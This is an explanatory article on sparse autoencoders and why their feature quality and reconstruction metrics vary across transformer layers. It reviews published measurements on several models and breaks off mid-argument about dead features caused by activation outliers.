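# Why the quality of sparse autoencoder features varies across the layers of a transformer

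## Background: layers, sparse autoencoders and how features are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite those activations as sums of a few recurring directions, called features. Many features are easy to describe, such as text in Arabic script or legal terms. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by breaking it into parts that a person can understand. A language model has many layers, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer they want to study. The features from some layers score better than those from others.

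### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it:

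x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Their paper, *Gemma Scope*, describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. One block's output is typically a small fraction of the total, so a large error in it does little damage downstream, whereas a large error in the stream does a lot. Because the stream is a sum, an SAE on it at layer 20 has to account for everything the initial token vector and all the layers so far have left there, not only layer 20's contribution.

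The length of the vector (its activation norm) tends to grow as layers add to it, so transformers place a normalisation layer before each block to keep the block's input on a steady scale. RMSNorm, the version in Gemma 2, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Before the multiplication, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm, common in older models, also subtracts the mean. Either way, the block receives the vector's direction but not its length, so a contribution of fixed size makes up a smaller share of the block's input as the rest of the stream grows.

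After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. Multiplying any other direction in the stream by the same matrix shows which tokens that direction promotes. This method is called the logit lens. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of it to a one-layer transformer. An Arabic-script feature raised the scores of Arabic characters, and removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, whose top tokens were all forms of the closing parenthesis. The logit lens is less reliable at early layers because it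 skips what the layers in between would do with the direction.

### Superposition and the SAE

Single neurons are a poor unit for taking a network apart. One neuron that Bricken and colleagues examined responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and the interference between them stays tolerable as long as few are active at once. In symbols, an activation is x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₘgₘ, where m is far larger than the number of dimensions and almost all the coefficients a are zero. The directions g are the model features, which the language model itself is presumed to use. Nobody has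 a list of them, and Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model really consists of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

Finding the coefficients means recovering a long list of numbers from a much shorter one, which is possible only because the long list is nearly all zeros. An SAE makes the attempt in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

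f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are learned matrices and b and c learned offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector f has one entry per feature, often many times more entries than x. Each row of E is a feature's encoder direction, which decides when the feature is active. Each column of D is its decoder direction, which the feature writes into the reconstruction x̂, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

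loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most activations to zero. The columns of D must have length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

A toy example with two dimensions and four features shows how the penalty can differ between two exact reconstructions of the same activation. Let the dictionary be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₄ = (−0.8, 0.6). The activation x = (2.6, 0.8) equals both 2d₁ + 1d₃ and 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. Each sum uses two features, but the coefficients add up to 3.0 in the first and 3.4 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty.

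The encoder must recover the 2 and the 1 with a single matrix multiplication. For d₁, the row (1, −0.75) works, because 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2. This row is perpendicular to d₃, so d₃ adds nothing to the reading for d₁. For d₃, the row (0, 1.25) gives 1, and the rows for d₂ and d₄ need only give negative values. But the row for d₃ would also give 1.25 on an activation made of d₂ alone, even though d₃ is absent. Such errors are hard to avoid in two dimensions and become rarer, but do not disappear, with thousands of dimensions and few active features.

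The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients below their correct values, as the same example shows. Lowering both coefficients by 0.1, to 1.9 and 0.9, moves the reconstruction to (2.44, 0.72). The squared error is now 0.032, but the penalty has dropped by 0.2λ, so for any λ above 0.16 the wrong coefficients give a lower loss than the right ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with a TopK encoder, f = TopK(E(x − c)), which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This removes the L1 penalty from the loss and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets each feature to zero below a learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

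### Measures of sparsity and reconstruction

L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would get 0, and a perfect one 1. A good value does not prove that the SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of them active often and most of them rarely. Four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost exclusively the frequent ones.

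Loss increase more closely reflects how the language model uses its activations. The experimenter runs the model on text, replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 25 to 40, a loss increase of about 0.47. The loss increase depends heavily on how many features the SAE may use. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) has results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. With a dictionary of 4,096 features, the loss increase was 0.579 at an L0 of 19, 0.365 at 38 and 0.007 at 626. A dictionary of 65,536 features reduced the first figure to 0.378. Comparing the loss increase at two layers therefore means little unless the SAEs have similar L0 and the same dictionary size.

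Many papers convert loss increase into "loss recovered", a percentage on a scale where 0 is the model's loss with the activations set to zero and 100 is its normal loss. These percentages make SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The SAE with a loss increase of 0.579 still recovers 92.2%. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

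A dead feature is one that never, or almost never, activates. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. They saw up to 90% dead features when they took no countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE when they did. The share also depends on the length of the text passages. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs with 131,000 features per layer on 10 million tokens of web text. They found that 15% of the features never fired with passages of 256 tokens, but only 5% never fired with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training.

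### The autointerpretability score

None of these numbers says whether a person could understand a feature. For that, researchers ask a language model to describe the feature and then test the description. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised the procedure for single neurons in 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAE features as follows:

1. Collect active texts. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, measured the feature's activation on every token, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
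2. Write a description. GPT-4 received five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and proposed an explanation of when the feature fires.
3. Predict activity on other texts. GPT-3.5 received the description and estimated the activation on each token of ten new fragments, five of them highly activating and five random.
4. Score the prediction. The score is the correlation between the estimated and the real activations.

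Among the first few features at layer 1 of Pythia-70M, "words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms and court references 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. Each score is based on only 640 tokens, and the procedure skips features that are active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so a layer's average leaves out the rarest features. The procedure can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because the test included few sentences where "stop" appears but the feature is inactive.

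Paulo and colleagues replaced token-by-token simulation with a simpler test called detection, in which a judge model reads the feature's description and a passage and says only whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. They reason that SAE features are inactive nearly all the time, so the main thing to predict is whether a feature fires at all, and a fair test must include plenty of text where it doesn't. Detection costs at most a fifth as much as simulation and agrees about equally well with human ratings (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60). It is more forgiving, however, because the judge doesn't have to find the right token. In a related test called fuzzing, particular tokens are marked and the judge says whether the marks are correct. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

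Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned detection into part of a standard test suite. For each feature the judge sees 14 passages in shuffled order: ten random ones, two with the highest activations and two drawn with a preference for stronger activations. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the score as

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ = y]

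which is the share of the M passages on which the judge's verdict ŷ matches the truth y. A judge that answered "inactive" every time would already get about 10 out of 14, or 0.71, if the feature is silent on the random passages. Scores of this kind therefore crowd into a narrow band near the top, and one cannot set them beside the older correlations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839, and he calculates that a gap of less than 0.016 between two single runs may be noise. Even a larger gap does not prove that one SAE has found more model features than the other. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, or with the decoder kept close to random values, and reported interpretability of 0.87 for these baselines against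 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. A high score is also weak evidence that the features will be useful in practice. Across 90 SAEs, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between interpretability and how well the features steered the model's output.

Researchers now apply the recipe almost routinely at every depth. Lieberum and colleagues used the same learning rate in all their training runs, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all layers of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Even with the same recipe, measured feature quality varies from layer to layer, and researchers disagree about why. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) saw weaker results late in the model and suggested that SAEs may work less well there, or that the scoring procedure may be poor at describing what late features do.

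## What has been measured at different depths

### A shrinking lead in Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with four other sets of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M: the stream's own coordinate axes, random directions, and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of activations differs most from a bell curve. The researchers scored 150 features per method with the simulation procedure.

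In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than any of the alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. At layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE features had almost no advantage.

ICA was the strongest of the four baselines, probably because its goal is close to an SAE's. When many features are active at once, their combined effect on an arbitrary direction tends towards a bell curve. A direction that belongs to a single rare feature has values near zero most of the time and a few very large ones, and ICA looks for directions with this pattern. ICA was also run on less data than the other methods, about 4 million activations, because it converged slowly. PCA used as much data as the SAEs.

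The lead can shrink without the SAE features getting worse. If the features scored 0.4 at every layer while ICA rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the lead would disappear even though the SAE features were equally easy to describe at every layer. Much of the later discussion treats this result as a decline in the features themselves, which is a stronger claim.

Cunningham and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the pattern. SAEs might work less well in later layers. Later features might be more complex, because they build on earlier ones. Or later features might be best explained by their effect on the model's output, which the describing model never saw. They also noted that language models are known to sometimes miss patterns that centre on the next or previous token, although GPT-4 wrote explanations nearly as good as those of humans who had similar data. The paper doesn't test these possible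 reasons against one another.

### Does the choice of passages create the pattern?

The score is calculated over both passages on which a feature is highly active and random ones, which can make it misleading on the residual stream. Suppose a feature's activations are 8, 10, 8, 10 in a passage full of numbers and 0, 2, 0, 2 in a random passage. Given the description "numbers", the simulator predicts 9 for every token in the first passage and 1 for every token in the second. The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.97, although the predictions capture none of the variation within either passage.

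In preliminary experiments at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, SAE features scored no higher than the coordinate axes on a mix of highly active and random passages, but beat every baseline on each kind of passage separately. Some axes stayed high throughout a passage, such as one made up mostly of numbers, so a vague description was enough to tell that passage from a random one. Mixing can therefore raise the baselines' scores and make the SAE's lead look smaller than it is.

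In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison across layers using only random passages. All scores fell considerably, but the SAE features still scored higher than the baselines, most clearly in the early layers. The mixture of passages is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the weaker late results. However, this version probably understates the SAE features' advantage, because they activate less often than the baseline directions, and random passages contain few strong activations of rare features.

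The share of features left out of a layer's average can also change with depth. When the same researchers trained SAEs on MLP blocks, a large fraction of the features stayed active in the early layers, but many died in the middle and later layers. In a dictionary with twice as many features as the block had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score.

### Scores layer by layer in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

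In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, the score itself does decline with depth. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the attention output of every layer and inspected 30 randomly chosen live features from each by hand. They judged 97% of the features interpretable at layers 0, 2 and 4, against 60% at layer 8 and 63% at layer 11. The decline is uneven, with 77% at layer 3 and 80% at layer 10. A sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points when the share is 60%, so the differences between neighbouring layers mean little. Pooling the layers gives a more reliable comparison. About 160 of 180 features (89%) were judged interpretable in the first six layers and 128 of 180 (71%) in the last six, a gap of 18 points with a margin of error of about 8.

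The inspectors saw the tokens that each feature promotes as well as the text that activates it, so it is harder to dismiss their judgements on the grounds that they ignored outputs. But the result covers attention outputs, which contain only what one block adds, and may not hold for the residual stream. The SAEs also differed in sparsity, with an L0 of 3 at layer 0, between 15 and 21 at layers 1 to 10, and 8 at layer 11.

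Paulo and colleagues found nearly the reverse on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model with 42 layers. They scored about 300 features per layer from SAEs with 131,000 features, using detection (whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage) and fuzzing (whether the marked tokens are the ones the feature is active on). Scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few.

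Some of the published examples suggest that early features might do badly on these tests because some of them are vague. A layer 0 feature described as "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" scored 0.70 and 0.57 on the two tests, where guessing gives 0.5. A layer 5 feature for feminine pronouns and nouns scored 0.95 and 0.88. Not all early features are vague, though. Another layer 0 feature, for adjectives of expertise such as "skilled", scored 0.88 and 0.83.

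The choice of test passages may explain part of the disagreement with the Pythia result. Paulo and colleagues tested each Gemma feature on 100 passages where it was active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it was inactive. A description therefore had to fit weak activations as well as strong ones, while the Pythia test took half its passages from the strongest. The Gemma passages were also only 32 tokens long, which Paulo and colleagues expected would miss features that depend on longer contexts. If such features are more common deeper in the model, the flat result could hide an improvement with depth. The SAEs also differed in sparsity, with L0 ranging from 30 to 66 across the layers.

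### Peaks and dips in the middle

A benchmark that uses no language model as a judge puts the best layers in the middle. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wrote 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories on 1,000 subjects with the help of GPT-4.1. For the subject "computer", one story describes an immensely powerful machine and the other a useless device that cannot add two numbers. They ran both stories through the language model and the SAE and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, which gave two vectors, V₁ and V₂. The score is

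score = max |V₁ − V₂| + max |V₁ + V₂ − A| − 0.25 × sparsity

where A is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all story pairs. The first term is large if some feature responds very differently to the two stories, and the second if some feature responds unusually strongly or weakly to the subject. Among SAEs with 16,000 features at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Gemma-2-2B, those at layers 10 and 15 scored highest.

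Because of the two maxima, the score depends on one or two exceptional features per story pair and is a poor measure of a typical feature. It may also depend on the size of the activations. Gulko and colleagues state that they first rescale the values to a common range, but their worked example reports 109.3 for the first term and 195.9 for the second, far outside the usual range of 0 to 1. If raw size affects the score, layers with larger activations have an advantage unrelated to interpretability. The benchmark's agreement with SAEBench (a rank correlation of 0.71) doesn't resolve these concerns, because Gulko and colleagues chose the factor 0.25 to maximise that agreement. In addition, their comparisons of SAE designs and dictionary sizes within the SAEBench set all used layer 12, and the SAEs in the depth comparison had no publicly available SAEBench scores.

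The middle of the network looks worse in He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, who trained a language model to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. Their training rewarded descriptions from which another model could write text that activated the feature. They then tested the descriptions on 300 new features per layer, with three measures:

- Generative accuracy: a model writes ten sentences from the description, and the score is the share that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation.
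- Input score: a model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation.
- Output score: the experimenters amplify the feature while the language model writes, and do the same with two random features. A judge must pick out the text that fits the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

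In Gemma-2-9B, He and colleagues measured layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37, which lie at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the model's depth. All three measures peaked at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. The input score then recovered to above 80% and stayed there, while the output score fell to its lowest value at 90% depth. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, they again found a dip, a much larger one, at the middle of the three layers measured.

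The dip doesn't seem to be specific to their trained describer. They ran four other description methods at two layers of each model, including methods that used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the descriptions. In Gemma-2-27B, the five methods had input scores between 55% and 83% at layer 10 and between 27% and 51% at layer 22. Output scores at layer 22 were 33 to 40%, close to guessing. In Gemma-2-9B, every method had a lower input score at layer 20 than at layer 31, though the trained describer's scores differed by only 7 points (77% and 84%). With 300 features per layer, each of those two scores has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. He and colleagues conclude that features in the middle layers are inherently harder to put into words. That is possible, but they tested one SAE per layer, and a poorly trained SAE at layer 22 would produce the same numbers.

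Even two tests of what activates a feature can show opposite trends across layers. Between layers 15 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, the trained describer's input score rose from 68% to 78% while its generative accuracy fell from 58% to 52%. The other four methods showed the same two trends. The input score counts any difference between the two groups of sentences, however small, whereas generative accuracy requires strong activations. Descriptions of the deeper features were apparently more often roughly right but less often precise enough to produce strong activations.

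Unlike the output scores, which fall in late layers, the intervention score that Paulo and colleagues measured in Gemma-2-9B was higher in later layers. They amplified each feature until the model's predictions changed by a fixed amount, then let the model write up to eight tokens. The score measured how much more likely a second model found the feature's description after reading that text. They attribute the higher scores in later layers to the shorter distance to the output. Random directions had no interpretable effect even in late layers, so the features' lead over this baseline widened with depth.

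The two results are compatible if the source of the description matters. Paulo and colleagues gave their describer the tokens that the feature made more likely. In the study by He and colleagues, training started from descriptions of activating text and rewarded the describer for activating the feature, so it did little to teach the describer about outputs. A late feature's effect may be easy to name once seen but hard to guess from the text that activates the feature. The dictionaries also differed in size, with 131,000 features in one case and 16,000 in the other, which could account for some of the difference in results.

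### Scores without descriptions, and scores without learning

All these tests except *CE-Bench* and the inspection of GPT-2 small depend on a written description, so a low score can mean either an incoherent feature or a bad description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a test that needs no description, called intruder detection, in which a judge has to find the one passage in five that does not activate a feature. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from the MLP outputs of SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers, and were right 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on individual features correlated with theirs at 0.84, while detection scores correlated with theirs at 0.50.

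The features came from layers 9, 15, 21 and 27, but Paulo and Belrose report only combined results for all four. With about 14 features per layer, only a very large difference between layers would have been noticeable. Running the same test on a few hundred features per layer of Gemma-2-27B would help explain the dip at layer 22. If judges could find the intruder as often at layer 22 as at layer 10, the features would be coherent and the dip would be due to poor descriptions.

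A high score at some layer is also weak evidence that the SAE has found something the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, the features had autointerpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network's activations still contain information about the input tokens, and features that respond to particular tokens are easy to describe. A fair comparison between layers would therefore include, at each depth, the score from a randomised copy of the model.

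The table separates studies of the score itself from those that measure a lead over some baseline at the same layer.

| Study | Model and activations | Yardstick | Score or lead | Shape with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | Simulation score | Lead over four baselines | Shrinks; almost gone in the last layer |
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 small, attention outputs | Human inspection | Score | Uneven decline |
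| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, residual stream | Detection and fuzzing | Score | Lowest in the earliest layers, then flat |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, residual stream | Intervention score | Score, and lead over random directions | Rises |
| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | Contrasting stories | Score | Highest at layers 10 and 15 of 26 |
| He and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, residual stream | Input score | Score | Peak at 30%, dip at 50%, recovery |
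| He and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, residual stream | Output score | Score | Peak at 30%, dip at 50%, lowest at 90% |
| He and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B, residual stream | All three measures | Score | Dip at the middle of three layers |
| Paulo and Belrose | SmolLM2-135M, MLP outputs | Intruder detection | Score | Layers pooled, so no shape |

These results don't support a general decline with depth. The two studies that report an overall fall used small, older models, and only the one on attention outputs clearly shows a fall in the score itself. On the residual streams of Gemma 2, no test of what activates a feature shows a steady fall, and the input score in Gemma-2-9B is higher at 90% depth than at 50%. A shrinking lead over ICA or a similar baseline is harder to rule out in these larger models, because none of the Gemma 2 studies compares detection, fuzzing or input scores with such a baseline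 at each layer.

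## The view that dictionaries fit later layers less well

Cunningham and colleagues' most direct explanation for their weak results in later layers was that SAEs themselves work less well there. An SAE can use only a roughly fixed number of active features per token. If a late activation consists of more parts than an early one, the same number of features captures less of it, and some features may have to represent several parts at once. The features would then be worse however well anyone described or tested them.

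Later layers may be harder to fit because the residual stream accumulates information. At the input it contains little beyond the current token. Each block then adds to it, and what is added stays unless a later block cancels it. As a simple model, suppose an activation is the sum of s perpendicular parts of equal strength, and the SAE has k active features that capture one part each. The SAE then explains k/s of the variance. With 16 active features, it explains all of the variance when s is 16, 80% when s is 20, and half when s is 32. A wider dictionary would not help unless it learned frequent combinations of parts as single features.

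The way reconstruction error changes with text position offers indirect support for this view. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error on the residual stream starts near zero at the beginning of a passage, then rises and gradually levels off. Later tokens have more context, so their activations plausibly contain more information. The error on MLP outputs, however, peaks at around the tenth token and then falls slightly. These curves also compare positions within one layer, so they don't directly test whether dictionaries fit later layers less well.

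### Explained variance in a clinical model

The most complete layer-by-layer figures come from *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026). The paper studies FlatASCEND, a small transformer with eight layers and 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Each event, such as a high troponin result or a dose of warfarin, is one token. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath trained TopK SAEs at ten points, from the input to the final normalisation, each with 3,072 features and 16 active at a time. They trained one set of SAEs on outpatient records from INSPECT and another on intensive care records from MIMIC-IV.

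| Point in the model | Explained variance, intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | Explained variance, outpatients (INSPECT) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Layer 1 | 0.984 | 0.972 |
| Layer 2 | 0.952 | 0.927 |
| Layer 3 | 0.919 | 0.891 |
| Layer 4 | 0.910 | 0.874 |
| Layer 5 | 0.901 | 0.859 |
| Layer 6 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Layer 7 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Layer 8 | 0.886 | 0.857 |
| After the final normalisation | 0.884 | 0.860 |

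A second experiment, at layer 6 on INSPECT, supports the idea of a fixed budget. Explained variance was 0.671 with 8 active features, 0.848 with 16 and 0.939 with 32. Quadrupling the dictionary from 1,536 to 6,144 features raised it only from 0.842 to 0.851. Layer 6 with 32 active features also did better than layer 2 with 16. The SAE at layer 6 therefore seems to need more active features rather than a larger dictionary. Sainsbury and colleagues also found that features from repeated training runs matched less closely at deeper layers.

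The shape of the decline is a problem for the view, though. On both datasets, about 70% of the total fall happens in the first three steps. In Pythia-70M, by contrast, the SAE's lead over other methods was large in the early layers and nearly gone in the last. The near-perfect start may also be peculiar to this model, whose vocabulary of fewer than 240 events is many times smaller than a language model's. A dictionary of 3,072 features has room for a separate feature for every event, so one active feature could be enough at the input.

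On INSPECT, the decline also stops at layer 6 and partly reverses. Sainsbury and colleagues describe a U-curve on both datasets, but their figures for MIMIC-IV fall at every step. The recovery on INSPECT is only 0.012, and with one value per layer it is hard to know how much of that is chance. Still, the same architecture produced differently shaped curves on the two datasets. A defender of the view could reply that the last layers discard information that the next prediction no longer needs. That may well be true, but then the explanation would be how much information an activation contains, and depth would be only a rough guide to that amount.

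### Loss increase in Llama and Gemma

In a large language model, the evidence depends on the measure. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 features on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For layers 7, 15 and 23 they plotted the results for both sizes and for two designs, TopK and the older L1 type, at L0 values from about 50 to 140. The approximate ranges are:

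| Layer | Explained variance | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| 23 | 0.68 to 0.76 | 0.30 to 0.54 |

The SAEs increase the model's loss clearly more at deeper layers. Even the best SAE at layer 23 increases it more than the worst at layer 15. Explained variance does not decline with depth and may rise slightly. Differences in activation scale are unlikely to explain the pattern, because the team rescaled the activations at each layer to a common length before training, which stops the L1 penalty from weighing more heavily on some layers than on others.

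The last layer seems to be a special case. When He, Shu and colleagues applied the SAEs to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the only residual-stream SAEs that got markedly worse were those at layer 31.

Lieberum and colleagues measured the increase in loss and the share of variance left unexplained at several levels of sparsity, for layers spread evenly through the Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying. This is evidence against a sudden failure late in the model, but a gradual decline is still possible.

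Before these releases, SAE collections covering every layer existed mainly for small, older models such as GPT-2 small. In some of these collections, the SAEs are hard to compare across layers because their sparsity varies. For example, the attention-output SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained in 2024 had far fewer active features at layer 0 than at the layers after it, which made reconstruction harder at layer 0.

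### Why the two measures disagree

Explained variance measures the size of an SAE's errors, while the increase in loss depends on how those errors affect the rest of the model. Suppose 99% of the variation at some layer lies along a direction that has no effect on later layers, and 1% lies along a direction that determines whether the next word is "he" or "she". An SAE that reproduces only the first direction has an explained variance of 0.99, but the model can no longer choose the right pronoun reliably. If an SAE instead reproduces all the variation along the second direction and half of it along the first, its explained variance is only 0.505, but it doesn't increase the loss.

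*Gemma Scope* shows the same kind of gap on real activations. In the middle layers, the dictionaries left about the same share of the variance unexplained for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the increase in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream.

The same SAE can also raise a model's loss by different amounts in different settings. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the TopK SAE with 128,000 features raised the base model's loss by 0.162. At the same L0, it raised the instruction-tuned model's loss on chat conversations by 0.090. He, Shu and colleagues think the second increase was smaller because the chat tasks are less sensitive to errors, rather than because the SAE suits the tuned model better.

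Sensitivity may also differ between layers. After layer 7, another 24 layers process the damaged activation and might make up for some of what is missing, perhaps by using redundant information elsewhere in the stream. After layer 23, only eight remain. Adding random noise of the same size relative to the activation at both layers would test this. If the noise also did about three times as much damage at layer 23, the rising loss increase would reflect the language model's sensitivity and be little evidence that the later dictionaries fit less well.

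The definition of explained variance also matters. He, Shu and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the average activation, so reproducing that constant average raises an SAE's score. If activations have an average squared length of 100, with 75 from the constant average and 25 from variation between tokens, a squared error of 10 gives an explained variance of 0.90 by their formula and 0.60 by the usual one. Their figures could therefore hold steady across layers if the constant part grows with depth, even as SAEs capture a shrinking share of the variation between tokens.

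### What the SAE leaves out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reproduce is nicknamed "dark matter". If late activations exceed the SAE's budget, this error should vary predictably from one activation to another. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested whether the activation predicts the length of the error vector, using the best linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's entries, fitted to the error length). Across all the models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels in the study, the probe accounted for 70 to 95% of the variance in error length.

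Some activations are therefore predictably harder for SAEs to reproduce than others, as one would expect if certain tokens carry more information than the active features can express. But the errors are highly predictable at every layer in the study, and predictable errors need not be large, so the finding does not show that SAEs fit later layers less well. The errors were generally less predictable for sparser and wider SAEs, and at some layers also for extremely dense ones.

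### Dead features and outlier dimensions

Dictionaries for later layers can also be worse because more of their features are dead. In the 2023 study of Pythia-70M, many features died in the MLP dictionaries for the middle and later layers. If 70% of 32,000 features are dead, only 9,600 remain to describe the activations.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced much of the problem to initialization. In some layers, a few dimensions of the activation have a large and nearly constant value on every token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new SAE has random encoder rows of length one and offsets of zero. If a row has a weight of +0.01 on the outlier dimension, that dimension contributes +10 on every token. All the other dimensions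 together typically add or subtract only about 1, so the feature will fire on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the contribution is −10 and the feature will never fire.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Split the encoder's reading. If μ is the average activation, the reading of a row w is w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ). The first term, the shift, is the same for every token. Only the second, the signal, depends on the text.
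2. Compare the two terms. For random rows in d dimensions, the shift varies between features with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The signal varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, where σ lists the standard deviations of the separate dimensions. The ratio of the two is γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖.
3. Find the largest signal. If the signal follows a bell curve, its highest value over 100,000 tokens is about 4.26 standard deviations. A feature with a shift further below zero than this never fires.
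4. Count the features with such a shift. Their share is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

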